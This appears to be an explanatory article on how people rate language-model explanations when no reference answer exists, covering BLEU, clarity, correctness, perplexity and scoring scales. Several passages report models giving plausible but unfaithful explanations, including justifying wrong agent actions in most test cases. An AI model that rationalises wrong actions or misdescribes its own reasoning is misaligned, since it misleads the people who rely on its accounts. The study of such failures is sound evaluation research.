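# Human rating of explanations written by language models when no reference answer exists

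## What raters can check when there is no reference answer

Language models write explanations of such things as what a database rule means, what an undocumented program does, why a classifier chose one label over another, and why a patient needs a certain treatment. To evaluate these explanations, researchers usually ask people, called raters or annotators, whether the text is clear and correct, and whether it leaves things out or makes things up. Often there is no reference answer to compare it with. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer machine-written texts, and they treat the lack of reference answers as normal for such tasks.

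### A rule and two explanations

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as triples of subject, predicate and object, for example (Paris, capital of, France). Programs known as rule miners search such a graph for regularities and write them out as if-then rules. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li (2025), in *Rule2Text*, had language models put mined rules into plain English. One of their rules comes from Freebase, a large general-knowledge graph. With the long prefixes of its labels trimmed, it runs:

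`(?a, accommodation type, Luxury Resort) ⇒ (?a, price range, High end)`

A triple connects two entities through a relation, also called a predicate. This rule has two relations, accommodation type and price range. Luxury Resort and High end are constant entities because they stay the same wherever the rule applies, while ?a is a variable entity, a placeholder for any place to stay. An atom is one triple-shaped piece of a rule, with a variable in at least one of its entity slots. The atom to the left of the arrow is the body, which states the condition, and the atom to the right is the head, which states what follows. Freebase labels the price range relation /travel/accommodation/price_range, and many of its labels are longer and more obscure than that, which is why anyone would want an explanation.

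Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li quote two explanations of this rule. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote, "If an accommodation is a Luxury Resort, then it falls within the High end ..." Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote, "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range." The second explanation has half as many words and seems to leave out nothing of substance.

### What a reference answer is for

A reference answer is an explanation that someone wrote or approved in advance so that others can score new explanations against it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the usual setup for question answering, in which a judge is given a question, a "gold" reference answer, and a candidate answer, and marks the candidate correct or incorrect according to the reference.

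Once a reference exists, a program can do the marking. The best-known method is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed in 2002 for machine translation. It works on n-grams, meaning runs of n consecutive words, and starts from the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Repetition earns nothing extra: a candidate that consists of the word "the" seven times, set against "The cat is on the mat", gets 2/7 for single words, because the reference has only two of them. The full score is

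$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big)$$

where p₁ to p₄ are the shares for runs of one to four words. BP is a brevity penalty. It equals 1 unless the candidate is shorter than the reference, in which case it is e^(1−r/c), with r and c the lengths of the reference and the candidate. The result lies between 0 and 1.

If GPT-4o mini's sentence were the reference for the Luxury Resort rule, the score for Gemini's sentence would depend on how the scoring program treats "high-end". If the program splits it into two words, Gemini's sentence shares 6 of its 9 single words, 4 of 8 pairs, 3 of 7 runs of three and 2 of 6 runs of four with the reference. After a penalty factor of 0.46 for being short, it scores 0.21. If the program keeps "high-end" as one word, no run of three matches and the score is 0. Changing "High" to "Low" in GPT-4o mini's sentence makes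 it false, but the changed sentence would score 0.82.

That is a little unfair to BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues meant for averages over a whole collection of texts. They warned that scores on single sentences would often differ from human judgement. They also knew that a sentence typically has many "perfect" translations, and their human translator scored only 0.35 against four reference translations and 0.26 against two. Differences in style averaged out in their data, and BLEU ranked two human translators and three machine translation systems in the same order as human judges did.

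Averaging has helped much less with explanations. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected people's explanations of why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and trained a model to write such explanations. They scored one person's explanations against two other people's and got a BLEU of 22.51, on a scale of 0 to 100. The model's score was almost the same as the person's, at 22.40. But when the researchers read the model's explanations for the 80 of the first 100 test cases in which it had chosen the right label, they found 34.68% of them correct, counting partial credit.

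Later papers also found problems with automatic scores. *e-ViL* (2021) compared them with human ratings of 3,566 explanations of answers about images; the best correlation was 0.293, where 1 would be perfect. In *DesignQA* (2024), a test on engineering documents with one reference explanation per question, the four-word version of BLEU was always close to zero. *From Issues to Insights* (2026) abandoned such scores because they penalized good paraphrases and did not distinguish a file limit of "50MB" from one of "500MB".

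### Why nobody has written one

One reason to score explanations without a reference is that a single wording poorly represents all the good ones. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of how language models form explanatory hypotheses, recommends scoring without references when this is the case.

The other reason is the labour of writing reference explanations. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li considered hiring people to write explanations of rules, but the writers would have needed subject expertise, familiarity with logical notation, and new training for each knowledge graph because labelling conventions differ. The researchers instead had their strongest model write drafts, which people or a model judge then checked. They computed BLEU only after this process had produced two sets of 500 rules with approved explanations.

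In *Beyond Text Matching*, Shang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied model-written summaries of decompiled programs, which are code reconstructed by a tool from machine instructions. The original programmer's comment would be the obvious reference, but malware analysts do not have it, and even in open-source projects only a small fraction of functions have a usable one. Compilation can also change the code so much that the comment no longer fits what the analyst sees.

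References can also be wrong. Camburu and colleagues graded a sample of 1,000 of their human-written explanations and found an error rate of 9.62%. In *DKL* (2026), experts marked answers against gold ones and had a separate label for cases where the question or the gold answer was itself vague or incomplete. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test, gave raters an expert-verified reference answer only as guidance. A response could earn full marks for completeness even if it left out details of the reference that weren't needed to answer the question. Raters therefore had to decide what the question needed, which is a step towards rating without a reference.

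### Where the standard of truth lies

A rater who has no reference answer may still be able to check an explanation against its source, meaning the thing being explained and any material that comes with it. For example, "High-end accommodation is a luxury resort" reverses the direction of the Luxury Resort rule, and a rater who can read the rule will see the mistake without ever having seen a correct explanation. In *HEDS 3.0*, a standard form for describing human evaluations, Belz and Thomson (2024) ask whether raters judge each quality from the text alone, relative to the input, or relative to something outside the system. Raters can judge clarity from the text alone, but to judge correctness they need something to compare the text with, and how much of that they can get varies considerably between tasks.

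**The rater has the whole source.** This is the case when the model is explaining a logical rule or a program. Everything that an explanation of the Luxury Resort rule should contain is in the rule. The rater can therefore check whether the explanation matches the rule, but not whether the rule is reliable. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li kept mined rules that held in as few as one in ten of the cases that met their conditions, so an accurate explanation of a rule can still be a poor guide to hotel prices. Having the whole source also doesn't make rating easy. The three raters in the study by Shang and colleagues each had more than three years' experience in reverse engineering, and each needed about two weeks to rate 1,233 outputs.

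Raters need to find some of the evidence outside the source, and medical answers are the standard example. *AI Consilium* (2026) instructs physicians to check a model's report against the patient's case file and to treat any fact the report omits as absent rather than fill it in themselves. It also forbids a high mark for fluent text that contains fabricated data, weak clinical logic or an unsafe plan. Physicians can use the file to check whether a test result is fabricated, but they need broader medical knowledge to judge whether the plan is safe.

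Researchers have tried to narrow this gap in two ways. *SCORE* (2026) showed raters five retrieved documents beside each answer, which added some of the outside evidence to the source. *ClinConsensus* (2026) replaced the missing reference with up to 30 yes-or-no criteria per response, which two groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, applied to the same responses. Hard cases remained, typically responses that were broadly plausible but left a medication constraint or an emergency threshold unstated. Even with written criteria, raters still have to decide whether a hint is enough to meet them.

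When a model explains why it gave an answer, raters would need to check the explanation against the process that produced the answer, which they cannot see. According to *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025), it remains unclear whether the reasoning that models offer matches what they actually do. A reference answer would not help, because explanations that people wrote without regard to the model can test only whether its account is plausible (*Explainable Information Retrieval*, 2022). Plausible accounts can be false, and in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), raters preferred explanations whose description of how the recommender worked could not have been accurate.

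A single explanation can fall under all of these headings. For example, a model might write, "The patient's potassium was 7.0, which is dangerous, and that is why I advised admission." A rater can check the number against the case file and the danger against medical knowledge, but has no document that establishes whether the potassium level was why the model advised admission.

### The parts of a rating protocol

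A protocol is the fixed procedure raters follow to reach their judgements. Protocols have much the same parts from study to study, and the one by Shang and colleagues has all of them.

An item is the unit being rated, here one model output and the code it describes. Shang and colleagues had close to 2.8 million candidate outputs for each of their three tasks but could rate only 411. They drew 385 at random and added 26 so that every combination of model, processor type and compiler setting appeared at least once.

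The raters were three of the paper's own authors. In the review by Mei and colleagues, three is also the median number of raters among papers that give a number. Of the papers that describe their raters, half used domain experts and 31% used students. The choice of raters matters more when explanations have no reference answer, because raters must rely partly on their own competence to judge what they could otherwise check against an answer key.

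Rating instructions define each quality and the standard for each mark. Only about half of the papers in the review report them, so readers of the others have to guess what a "4 for correctness" meant. Even reported instructions can be unclear when one criterion covers very different faults. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the non-redundancy criterion covers needless repetition, irrelevant material and elements that do not appear in the input text, so a low mark could mean that the explanation was long-winded or that it was partly invented.

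The rating scale determines which answers a rater can give. Shang and colleagues asked for one overall score from 1 to 5, covering correctness, usefulness and a quality specific to the task, while the physicians in *AI Consilium* gave scores from 0 to 3. Yes-or-no judgements are the most common form in the review, used in 26% of papers, followed by agreement scales and choices between two texts, at 22% each. Raters can also rank several explanations by quality, but the top-ranked one may still be wrong.

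What raters can check depends on what they are shown. A rater who sees only Gemini's sentence about luxury resorts can judge how clear it is, but not whether it matches the rule. In *Rule2Text*, an earlier short paper on the same project, Shirvani-Mahdavi, Wingfield and colleagues (2025) gave raters both the rule and an instance of it, with a real entity in place of each variable.

It is better to hide facts that could sway raters, above all which model wrote the text. This is called blinding. Shang and colleagues kept the models anonymous. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) had raters judge whether a passage of text was relevant to a question, and showed them only the question and the passage. It hid the model's name and final answer, whether that answer was right, and the marks from automatic judges. A rater who knows that the answer was right may well judge the reasoning more kindly.

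Studies also differ in how they combine ratings. Shang and colleagues had three raters score each program summary and took the most frequent score when all three were within a point of each other. When the scores differed by two points or more, the raters met and agreed on a final score, which happened for 105 of the 411 summaries. *DKL* used the majority label, and a fourth expert decided when all three raters chose different labels. Only about 30% of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed report any procedure for resolving disagreements.

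## Rating clarity

Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li had their raters score clarity from 1 (very unclear) to 5 (very clear). They defined clarity as how easy an explanation is to understand "and how naturally it reads". Raters had to ignore whether the rule itself was sound, so a clear explanation of an unsound rule could get a 5.

### Ease and naturalness

This definition combines fluency and ease of understanding, which usually go together, but an explanation can have one without the other. One rule mined from Freebase is that if a rocket engine's oxidizer is hydrogen peroxide, its maker is NPO Energomash. A model might explain it as "Bipropellant engines with hydrogen peroxide as the oxidizer come from NPO Energomash." The sentence is fluent, but a reader who doesn't know the words "bipropellant" and "oxidizer" can't tell which engines it is about. Another model might write, "If rocket engine use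 hydrogen peroxide for make fuel burn, then company NPO Energomash is who built it." Almost anyone could understand that sentence, even though its grammar is bad.

A rater who gives a single score has to decide how much each quality counts. Two sentences might both get a 3 for opposite reasons, and the average would not show the difference.

Some scales favour naturalness. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) gives a fluency score of 3 out of 5 to text whose meaning is clear but whose wording is awkward, and a 5 only to text that could pass for a proficient native speaker's. *LingGen* (2024) defines fluency as how easy and natural a text is to read, the two qualities that Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li call clarity. *LingGen*'s example of a 3 is "She finishing work and walk park." On either scale, the jargon-filled rocket sentence would score higher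 than the clumsy one.

Ease of understanding also depends on the reader. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li wanted to make rules accessible to non-experts, but their three raters had experience with logical notation and training in the labels of each knowledge graph. The raters could also see each rule, so they already knew what each sentence was supposed to mean. The high scores they gave are good evidence that the explanations read well, but weaker evidence that a newcomer would understand them.

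### Rubrik: yes-or-no questions instead of a clarity score

Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (*Rubrik's Cube*, 2025) decided not to rate clarity. They collected 26 names that earlier research had used for qualities of explanations and argumentative writing, and found the definitions of clarity far too vague. In work on student essays, for example, clarity generally meant how clearly the author explains the essay's thesis. They also dropped fluency because it overlapped with grammaticality and conciseness.

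Their rubric, called Rubrik, is for explanations of a choice, such as an answer to a multiple-choice question. It distinguishes components, which are parts an explanation must have, from dimensions, which are qualities it must have. The evaluator begins by fixing the context, meaning the task, the audience and the purpose of the explanation, and then works through four steps:

1. Does the explanation state a choice (the action) and give a reason for it? If either is missing, its type is "none" and the evaluation ends. "The correct answer is A" gets no further than this.
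2. If both are present, the explanation is at least a commentary. The evaluator checks six dimensions, and a single failure makes it a bad commentary and ends the evaluation.
3. Does it offer evidence, from the question or from general knowledge? Without evidence it is a good commentary. With evidence it is a justification, which is good if the evidence is plausible and bad if not.
4. If a good justification also contains emotional appeals and qualifiers, such as hedges, it is an argument. It is a good argument if the writer's stance is clear.

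The eight dimensions are as follows.

| Dimension | What the evaluator checks | Type that requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | No errors that get in the way of comprehension | Commentary |
| Word choice | Language that suits the context, in well-formed sentences | Commentary |
| Cohesion | Suitable linking words, such as "because" and "therefore" | Commentary |
| Conciseness | No redundant, irrelevant or excess sentences | Commentary |
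| Appropriateness | Content that fits the cultural expectations of the context | Commentary |
| Coherence | Ideas that follow from one another and make sense as a whole | Commentary |
| Plausibility | Evidence consistent with human reasoning and general knowledge | Justification |
| Stance clarity | An unambiguous attitude on the writer's part | Argument |

A researcher learns more from a failed check than from a 2 for clarity, but some of the dimensions are less separate than they look. If the audience were lay readers, the jargon-filled rocket sentence would fail on word choice because its vocabulary doesn't suit them. The clumsy sentence would probably fail on word choice too, because it is badly formed. Word choice therefore combines two qualities, as clarity did.

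The procedure is also severe. An explanation with one superfluous sentence gets the same verdict, "bad commentary", as one that makes no sense. The evaluation then stops before anyone looks for evidence, so good evidence can't change the verdict.

To try out Rubrik, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues built CUBE, a dataset of more than 26,000 explanations written by seven people and six language models. Each explanation accompanied the writer's answer to a question on commonsense reasoning, logical fallacies, reading comprehension or essay grading. The researchers kept explanations of wrong answers and did not treat the human explanations as a standard. Two expert evaluators and GPT-4o then applied Rubrik to 920 of the explanations, covering 80 questions.

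Raters judged few explanations to be bad. When they did judge a language model's explanation to be bad, the reason was that it wasn't concise in about 97% of cases for open models and 99% for closed ones. Models seldom failed on word choice, cohesion or grammar. Among the human writers, the hired contractors mostly failed on coherence, and the professional language assessors mostly failed on grammaticality.

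How far this finding applies to other explanations depends on what counts as redundant. Rubrik's definition covers sentences that repeat information from the question, and one of the bad commentaries in the paper fails for that reason. But an explanation of a logical rule is supposed to restate the rule. Brevity may still help there. In Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li's study, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the most concise explanations and got the highest clarity scores, though it also got the highest correctness scores.

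Galvan-Sosa and colleagues report agreement between their two human evaluators of 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.878 on the individual checks. Both figures come from their own measure, which gives partial credit for near misses. When one evaluator chooses "commentary", the pair scores 0.67 if the other chooses "justification" and 0.5 if the other chooses "argument". One evaluator labelled 221 explanations as arguments and the other 422. If they had assigned labels at random in the proportions they actually used, they would have scored about 0.75. Chance agreement scores 0 on Krippendorff's alpha, the usual measure, so an alpha of 0.86 would be a much stronger result. The custom measure was lenient enough that Command R+, a language model that called 894 of the 920 explanations justifications, scored 0.831 against the human evaluators.

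### Rating clarity apart from correctness

In the last phase of Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li's study, models that scored higher for correctness also scored higher for clarity. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4.28 for correctness and 4.26 for clarity, GPT-4o mini 4.45 and 4.53, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 4.67 and 4.70. The link may be real, since a model that misreads a relation is likely to write a muddled sentence about it, and rules with three atoms scored lower than rules with two on both qualities for every model.

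Raters may also have formed one impression and let it influence both scores. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) points to psychology research showing that processing fluency, the ease with which the mind takes in information, affects how true and how useful a statement seems. Meaning can also affect judgments of fluency. In *Have Your Text and Use It Too!* (2020), crowd workers rated the fluency of texts, one of which contained the phrase "has a runway length of Shehbaz Sharif". The phrase is grammatical, but the researchers suspected that raters mistook such errors of meaning for lapses in fluency.

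Three pairs of averages can't settle whether raters judged clarity separately from correctness, but an earlier phase of Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li's study offers a better clue. When they told GPT-3.5 Turbo what type of thing each variable stood for, the average for correctness rose from 3.94 to 4.21, while clarity rose only from 4.12 to 4.19. If raters had been recording one general impression twice, both scores would probably have moved by similar amounts. Raters of simplified German texts in *DETECT* (2025) also kept simplicity and preservation of meaning fairly separate, with a correlation of only 0.25 between the two scores.

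A low correlation can also occur when scores barely vary, so it doesn't always mean that raters made separate judgements. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), a study of machine-written feedback to students, scores for clarity and understandability had a correlation of just 0.10 with the overall score, mainly because nearly all the feedback was fluent and the scores bunched near the maximum. Gemini's average of 4.70 suggests that scores for explanations of rules are also approaching the top of the scale.

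Researchers who want raters to judge clarity separately from correctness need definitions that keep the two apart. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, had people rate the "coherence" of explanations, defined as being sensible, clear and effective at capturing the rationale. A clear explanation that misses the rationale has no obvious place on that scale. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li separate the two better, and their longer paper adds that correctness does not include readability. But they don't tell raters to give full marks for clarity to an explanation that is easy to follow but gets the rule wrong. The guidelines in *LingGen* do require raters to disregard factual correctness and completeness.

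A stronger remedy is to hide the source while raters judge how the text reads. *RankME* (2018) tested this on 300 texts by three systems that turn structured data into sentences. Crowd workers rated each text for naturalness, informativeness (whether it gave all the useful information in the source) and overall quality. The correlation between naturalness and quality was 0.54 when workers rated all three together on a six-point scale with the source in view, and −0.01 when each rating had its own task and the source was hidden in the naturalness task.

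There are two reasons to be cautious about that drop. First, it concerns overall quality, which is not the same as correctness. Informativeness is closer to correctness, and its correlation with naturalness was only 0.15 to begin with. Second, raters agreed so little about naturalness on the six-point scale that the scores could hardly have correlated with anything. But when they ranked texts against each other, they agreed considerably better, and the correlation between naturalness and quality still fell, from 0.28 to −0.04. Hiding the source seems to have mattered more than separating the tasks. Raters also judged informativeness and quality in separate tasks, but they could see the source in both, and the correlation between informativeness and quality on the six-point scale rose from 0.00 to 0.54.

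*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a competition that used the same separation for 20 systems and a baseline. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) notes that this takes more resources, because researchers have to run several tasks instead of one. Researchers can use fewer resources by changing the order of the questions instead. In *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025), raters judged fluency before they saw the reference text, then judged how much of its meaning each output had kept.

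For explanations of rules, the rater would see only the explanation and score its clarity, then see the rule and score correctness. A person rating three models' explanations of one rule would need to score all three for clarity before seeing the rule, because otherwise they would already know it when they read the second explanation. "High-end accommodation is a luxury resort" could then correctly get a 5 for clarity, even though it reverses the Luxury Resort rule.

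### Perplexity as a substitute

Clarity ratings take time, and researchers sometimes use perplexity as an automatic substitute for the part that concerns natural wording. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to each token given those before it. For a text of n tokens,

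$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

If the model gave every token a probability of 1/30, the perplexity would be 30. Lower values mean more predictable text. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li computed perplexity with GPT-2, an older and much smaller model than the ones that wrote the explanations, and warned that perplexity does not indicate correctness.

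Perplexity is also a poor guide to clarity. Across the three models, perplexity fell as clarity rose, as one would hope. But within each model, explanations of two-atom rules were clearer than explanations of three-atom rules, even though they had higher perplexity.

| Model | Clarity, two atoms | Clarity, three atoms | Perplexity, two atoms | Perplexity, three atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.43 | 4.17 | 34.08 | 31.46 |
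| GPT-4o mini | 4.62 | 4.51 | 40.96 | 26.26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.76 | 4.68 | 29.98 | 25.62 |

Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li call the high perplexity of the two-atom rules somewhat unexpected. A likely reason is that simpler rules have shorter explanations, in which a rare name raises perplexity more. For example, a sentence has a perplexity of 20 if nine of its ten tokens have a probability of 1/10 and the other, a name like "Energomash", has a probability of 1/10,000. Ten more tokens with a probability of 1/10 would lower the perplexity to 14, though the sentence would be twice as long and no easier to understand. Longer sentences also give the model more context for predicting what comes next.

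Perplexity also doesn't depend on who is reading. The jargon in the first rocket sentence might be quite predictable to a language model trained on a lot of text about rockets. The bad grammar in the second would raise its perplexity without making it much harder for a person to use.

### Rated and tested understanding

Even a careful clarity rating measures how easy an explanation seemed, not whether people understood it. Researchers can test understanding by giving people a task that requires it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both measures with 200 participants in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* Their explanations were highlighted regions on a curve, not text, so the results apply to written explanations only by analogy.

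Each curve contained a peak or a valley that determined whether a simulated AI would label it class A or class B. The rest of the curve had bumps of similar size, so participants needed the highlighting to find the part that mattered. The highlighting covered exactly that part for some participants, while for others the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped. Baer and colleagues call this overlap correctness, but it is a form of faithfulness, since it concerns what determined the AI's decision. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, predicted the AI's label for 20 more without it, and then rated the explanations.

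Participants who saw exact highlighting predicted 69% of the labels correctly on average, where guessing would give 50%. Those who saw highlighting with 55% overlap averaged 52.5%, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of the group with exact highlighting.

Participants rated five statements, including one about their own understanding. In the group with exact highlighting, these ratings correlated with prediction accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups most correlations were close to zero, even at 85% overlap, where some participants still predicted well. Baer and colleagues then split the group with exact highlighting by accuracy. Among the 23 people who got at least 16 of the 20 labels right, the correlations were between 0.21 and 0.33, and among the other 28 they were around zero. This last result is tentative because the subgroups are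 small and splitting people by the outcome itself makes the correlations hard to interpret.

Good predictions did not prove full understanding either. Of those 23 successful participants, only 12 could name the peaks and valleys as the pattern the AI used. Nine described a wrong pattern and two reported none. Some of these 11 may have learned the pattern without being able to describe it.

A similar test for written explanations of rules would be easy to design. After reading "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range", a reader could say what the rule predicts about a luxury resort and whether it predicts that a hotel with high-end prices is a luxury resort. It does not. A reader who thought it did, but gave the sentence a 5 for clarity, would have found it easy to read and still misunderstood it.

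## Rating correctness

Besides clarity, Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li had raters score each explanation for correctness, from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5 (fully correct). A fully correct explanation had to contain every component of the rule and keep the rule's exact logical flow. Raters compared the explanation only with the rule, so an accurate explanation of a false rule could get a 5. In other studies, an explanation is correct if it is true, or if it gives a good reason for an answer.

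### Match, truth and support

A single correctness score can obscure whether an explanation matches its source, whether it is true, and whether it supports the answer it accompanies.

The rule that links hydrogen peroxide to NPO Energomash shows how the answers can differ. It is a bad rule because Britain's Gamma rocket engines, made by Bristol Siddeley, also used hydrogen peroxide as their oxidizer. Suppose a program uses the rule to fill gaps in the knowledge graph, predicts that NPO Energomash made a Gamma engine, and explains, "If a rocket engine's oxidizer is hydrogen peroxide, then its maker is NPO Energomash." This explanation matches the rule. It also supports the prediction, because anyone who believed it would have to conclude that NPO Energomash made the engine. But both the explanation and the prediction are false.

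A more cautious explanation might be "NPO Energomash has made some engines that use hydrogen peroxide." This is true, but it doesn't match the rule and only weakly supports the prediction. If the instructions said only "rate correctness", one rater could reasonably prefer the false explanation and another the cautious one.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define the difference between match and truth formally. They write about answers to factual questions, which they compare with reference answers, but a source can take the place of the reference. Let R be the source and c any claim in the explanation, and let R ⊨ c mean that R gives enough evidence for c. The explanation fails to match if

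$$\exists c:\ R \not\models c$$

and it is factually incorrect if

$$\exists c:\ R \models \neg c\ \text{ or }\ (c \text{ is specific and false}).$$

A claim that the source doesn't mention is therefore a mismatch even if it is true. For example, "Luxury resorts, such as many in the Maldives, are in the high-end price range" adds a true detail that isn't in the Luxury Resort rule. An explanation of a mined rule can also match the rule and still be false, as in the rocket example, because the rule itself may be false. Valjakka and colleagues don't list that case because they take the reference answers to be true.

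The choice of criterion affects results. In the same study, people checked 900 model-written answers for truth, and model judges labelled the same answers. For most pairs of judge and answering model, the judge's labels matched the people's more closely when it was instructed to assess truth than when it was instructed to check whether the reference supported every claim.

Researchers also differ on what counts as the source. *HalluLens* (2025) includes the model's training data, so an outdated statement can match the source and still be false. No rater could check an explanation against all of that training data.

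Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, examined whether models' explanations support their answers. They had four early language models answer questions about short passages and explain the answers. One question was whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. OpenAI's InstructGPT correctly copied their birth dates from the passage, 1835 for Atzerodt and 1808 for Johnson, and then answered Atzerodt. Its explanation matched the passage but supported Johnson as the answer.

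The opposite fault, an explanation that supports the answer but does not match the passage, was more common. On 250 artificial puzzles, when InstructGPT answered before explaining, its explanation supported the answer in 95.2% of cases but matched the passage in only 51.6%. Support was also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Judging answers right when the explanation matched the passage, and wrong otherwise, would have been correct in 89.6% of cases, compared with 57.2% when using support instead. This is because an answer that follows from a true explanation must be right, so an explanation that supports a wrong answer must contain something false.

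Later models show a similar gap. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave a graduate economics exam to 38 models. When the models had to explain their answers to the unmodified questions, a model judge rated 85.9% of the responses as coherent but only 57.9% as correctly reasoned.

Checking the facts in an explanation isn't enough to establish that the explanation is correct. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), language models explained an automated agent's actions, some of which were demonstrably wrong. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19 of 20. The figures they cited were numerically correct, so a rater who checked only the figures would have passed these explanations.

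Some protocols have raters judge truth and support separately, as when *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) had crowd workers rate whether an explanation was factual and whether it supported the label. Others combine the two. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, an explanation gets the lowest marks on one criterion if it contradicts either the predicted label or the input text. The bands of the seven-point scale also overlap, so a 3 falls in both "very bad" and "OK, but not good enough".

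### Rating the rule's own logic

To account for bad rules, Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li had raters score each rule's logic without considering the explanation. The scores were 1 (not logically sound), 2 (moderately logical) and 3 (logically sound).

This lets raters record their doubts about a rule separately, which should make them less likely to mark down the explanation instead. The averages from the second phase of the study suggest that it worked. The table compares the basic prompt with the one that included variable types. A mediated relation passes through an intermediate node in the graph, and a concatenated relation joins two labels into one.

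| Rules | Rule's logic (1–3) | Correctness, basic prompt (1–5) | Correctness, prompt with types (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two atoms | 2.50 | 4.22 | 4.25 |
| Three atoms | 2.62 | 3.78 | 4.18 |
| Simple relations | 2.59 | 4.04 | 4.32 |
| Mediated relations | 2.51 | 4.15 | 4.36 |
| Concatenated relations | 2.60 | 3.63 | 3.88 |

Rules with three atoms or concatenated relations scored slightly higher for logic, but their explanations scored lower for correctness. This is weak evidence that raters did not simply mark down the explanations of rules they disliked, which would have made the two scores move together. The differences in logic are at most 0.12, and longer rules and longer labels are also harder to explain, which could hide a small influence of one rating on the other. Comparing the two scores rule by rule would be a better test.

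A rating of a rule's logic shows whether the rule makes sense to people, not whether it is true. The Luxury Resort rule, for example, makes sense even to someone who hasn't checked any hotels. AMIE, the program that mined the rules, computes a different measure called standard confidence, which is the share of cases meeting the rule's condition in which the graph also contains the conclusion. If the graph listed eight engines that use hydrogen peroxide and gave NPO Energomash as the maker of six, the confidence would be 0.75. But the graph might be missing the British engines, which would make the rule look more reliable than it is.

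In rare cases Gemini 2.0 Flash added a comment on the rule itself: "Note: This rule is likely flawed." Such a note may be true and useful, but it isn't part of the rule, so a rater who checks only whether the explanation matches the rule might give the explanation a lower score. With a separate score for the rule's logic, researchers can check whether people also thought the rule was flawed.

### Scoring a partly wrong explanation

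Raters also need a way to turn errors into a score. If one sentence in a five-sentence explanation is wrong, every common type of scale loses some of that information.

| Scale | Likely score | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 4, or perhaps 2 if the wrong sentence is the main point | Which sentence is wrong, and whether the rater counted errors or weighed their importance |
| Yes or no | Incorrect | That four sentences are right |
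| Correct, partially correct or incorrect | Partially correct | Whether one sentence is wrong or four |

Graded scores lose more information when researchers average them. An average of 4 could mean that every explanation got a 4, or that three-quarters got a 5 and the rest got a 1, a difference that matters to anyone who has to rely on a single explanation.

Yes-or-no ratings penalize longer explanations when a single false detail makes the whole answer wrong, as it does under the standard used by Valjakka and colleagues. If each sentence independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, raters would reject 23% of five-sentence explanations and 40% of ten-sentence ones.

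An early study used "partially correct" as a middle category. Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, asked models whether a summary of a news article contained a factual error. Hired annotators then labelled more than 3,600 explanations of the supposed errors, written by 16 models. An explanation was "entirely correct" if all of it accurately described an error, and "partially correct" if it described at least one real error but also something mistaken or irrelevant. The other labels were "incorrect", "unrelated" and "no explanation".

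One summary referred to the television judge Mary Berry as "he". GPT-4 identified the wrong pronoun, and its explanation was entirely correct. Claude 1.3 identified it too, but its explanation was only partially correct because it also listed as an error that Berry had cited loyalty to the BBC, which the article reports.

Only three of the 16 models gave correct explanations more than half the time. The labels also distinguished kinds of failure that a yes-or-no score would have combined. MPT-7B-Chat and OpenAI's Davinci-003 gave similar shares of correct explanations, at 21% and 24%, but when Davinci-003 failed, it was much more likely to give no explanation. Laban and colleagues considered a missing explanation less harmful than a plausible but false one.

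For rating the summaries themselves, however, they preferred yes or no, arguing that the difference between two scores on a five-point scale is hard to interpret. As evidence, they used dialogue summaries that people had scored from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged 9% of the summaries with an average score of 1.5 to be free of factual errors, 46% of those with an average of 3, and 90% of those with an average of 5. But a middle score may be right for a summary with a debatable error, and a yes-or-no question doesn't make the error less debatable. Their own protocol for new summaries included a third label, "borderline".

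Finer scales can also be harder to apply consistently. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two annotators rated a language model's corrections to its own answers. Their agreement, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was at most 0.54 with five levels and at least 0.68 with two. They could not reliably distinguish a partial correction from an unchanged answer or a worse one. Raters of explanations could have the same trouble with a "partially correct" level.

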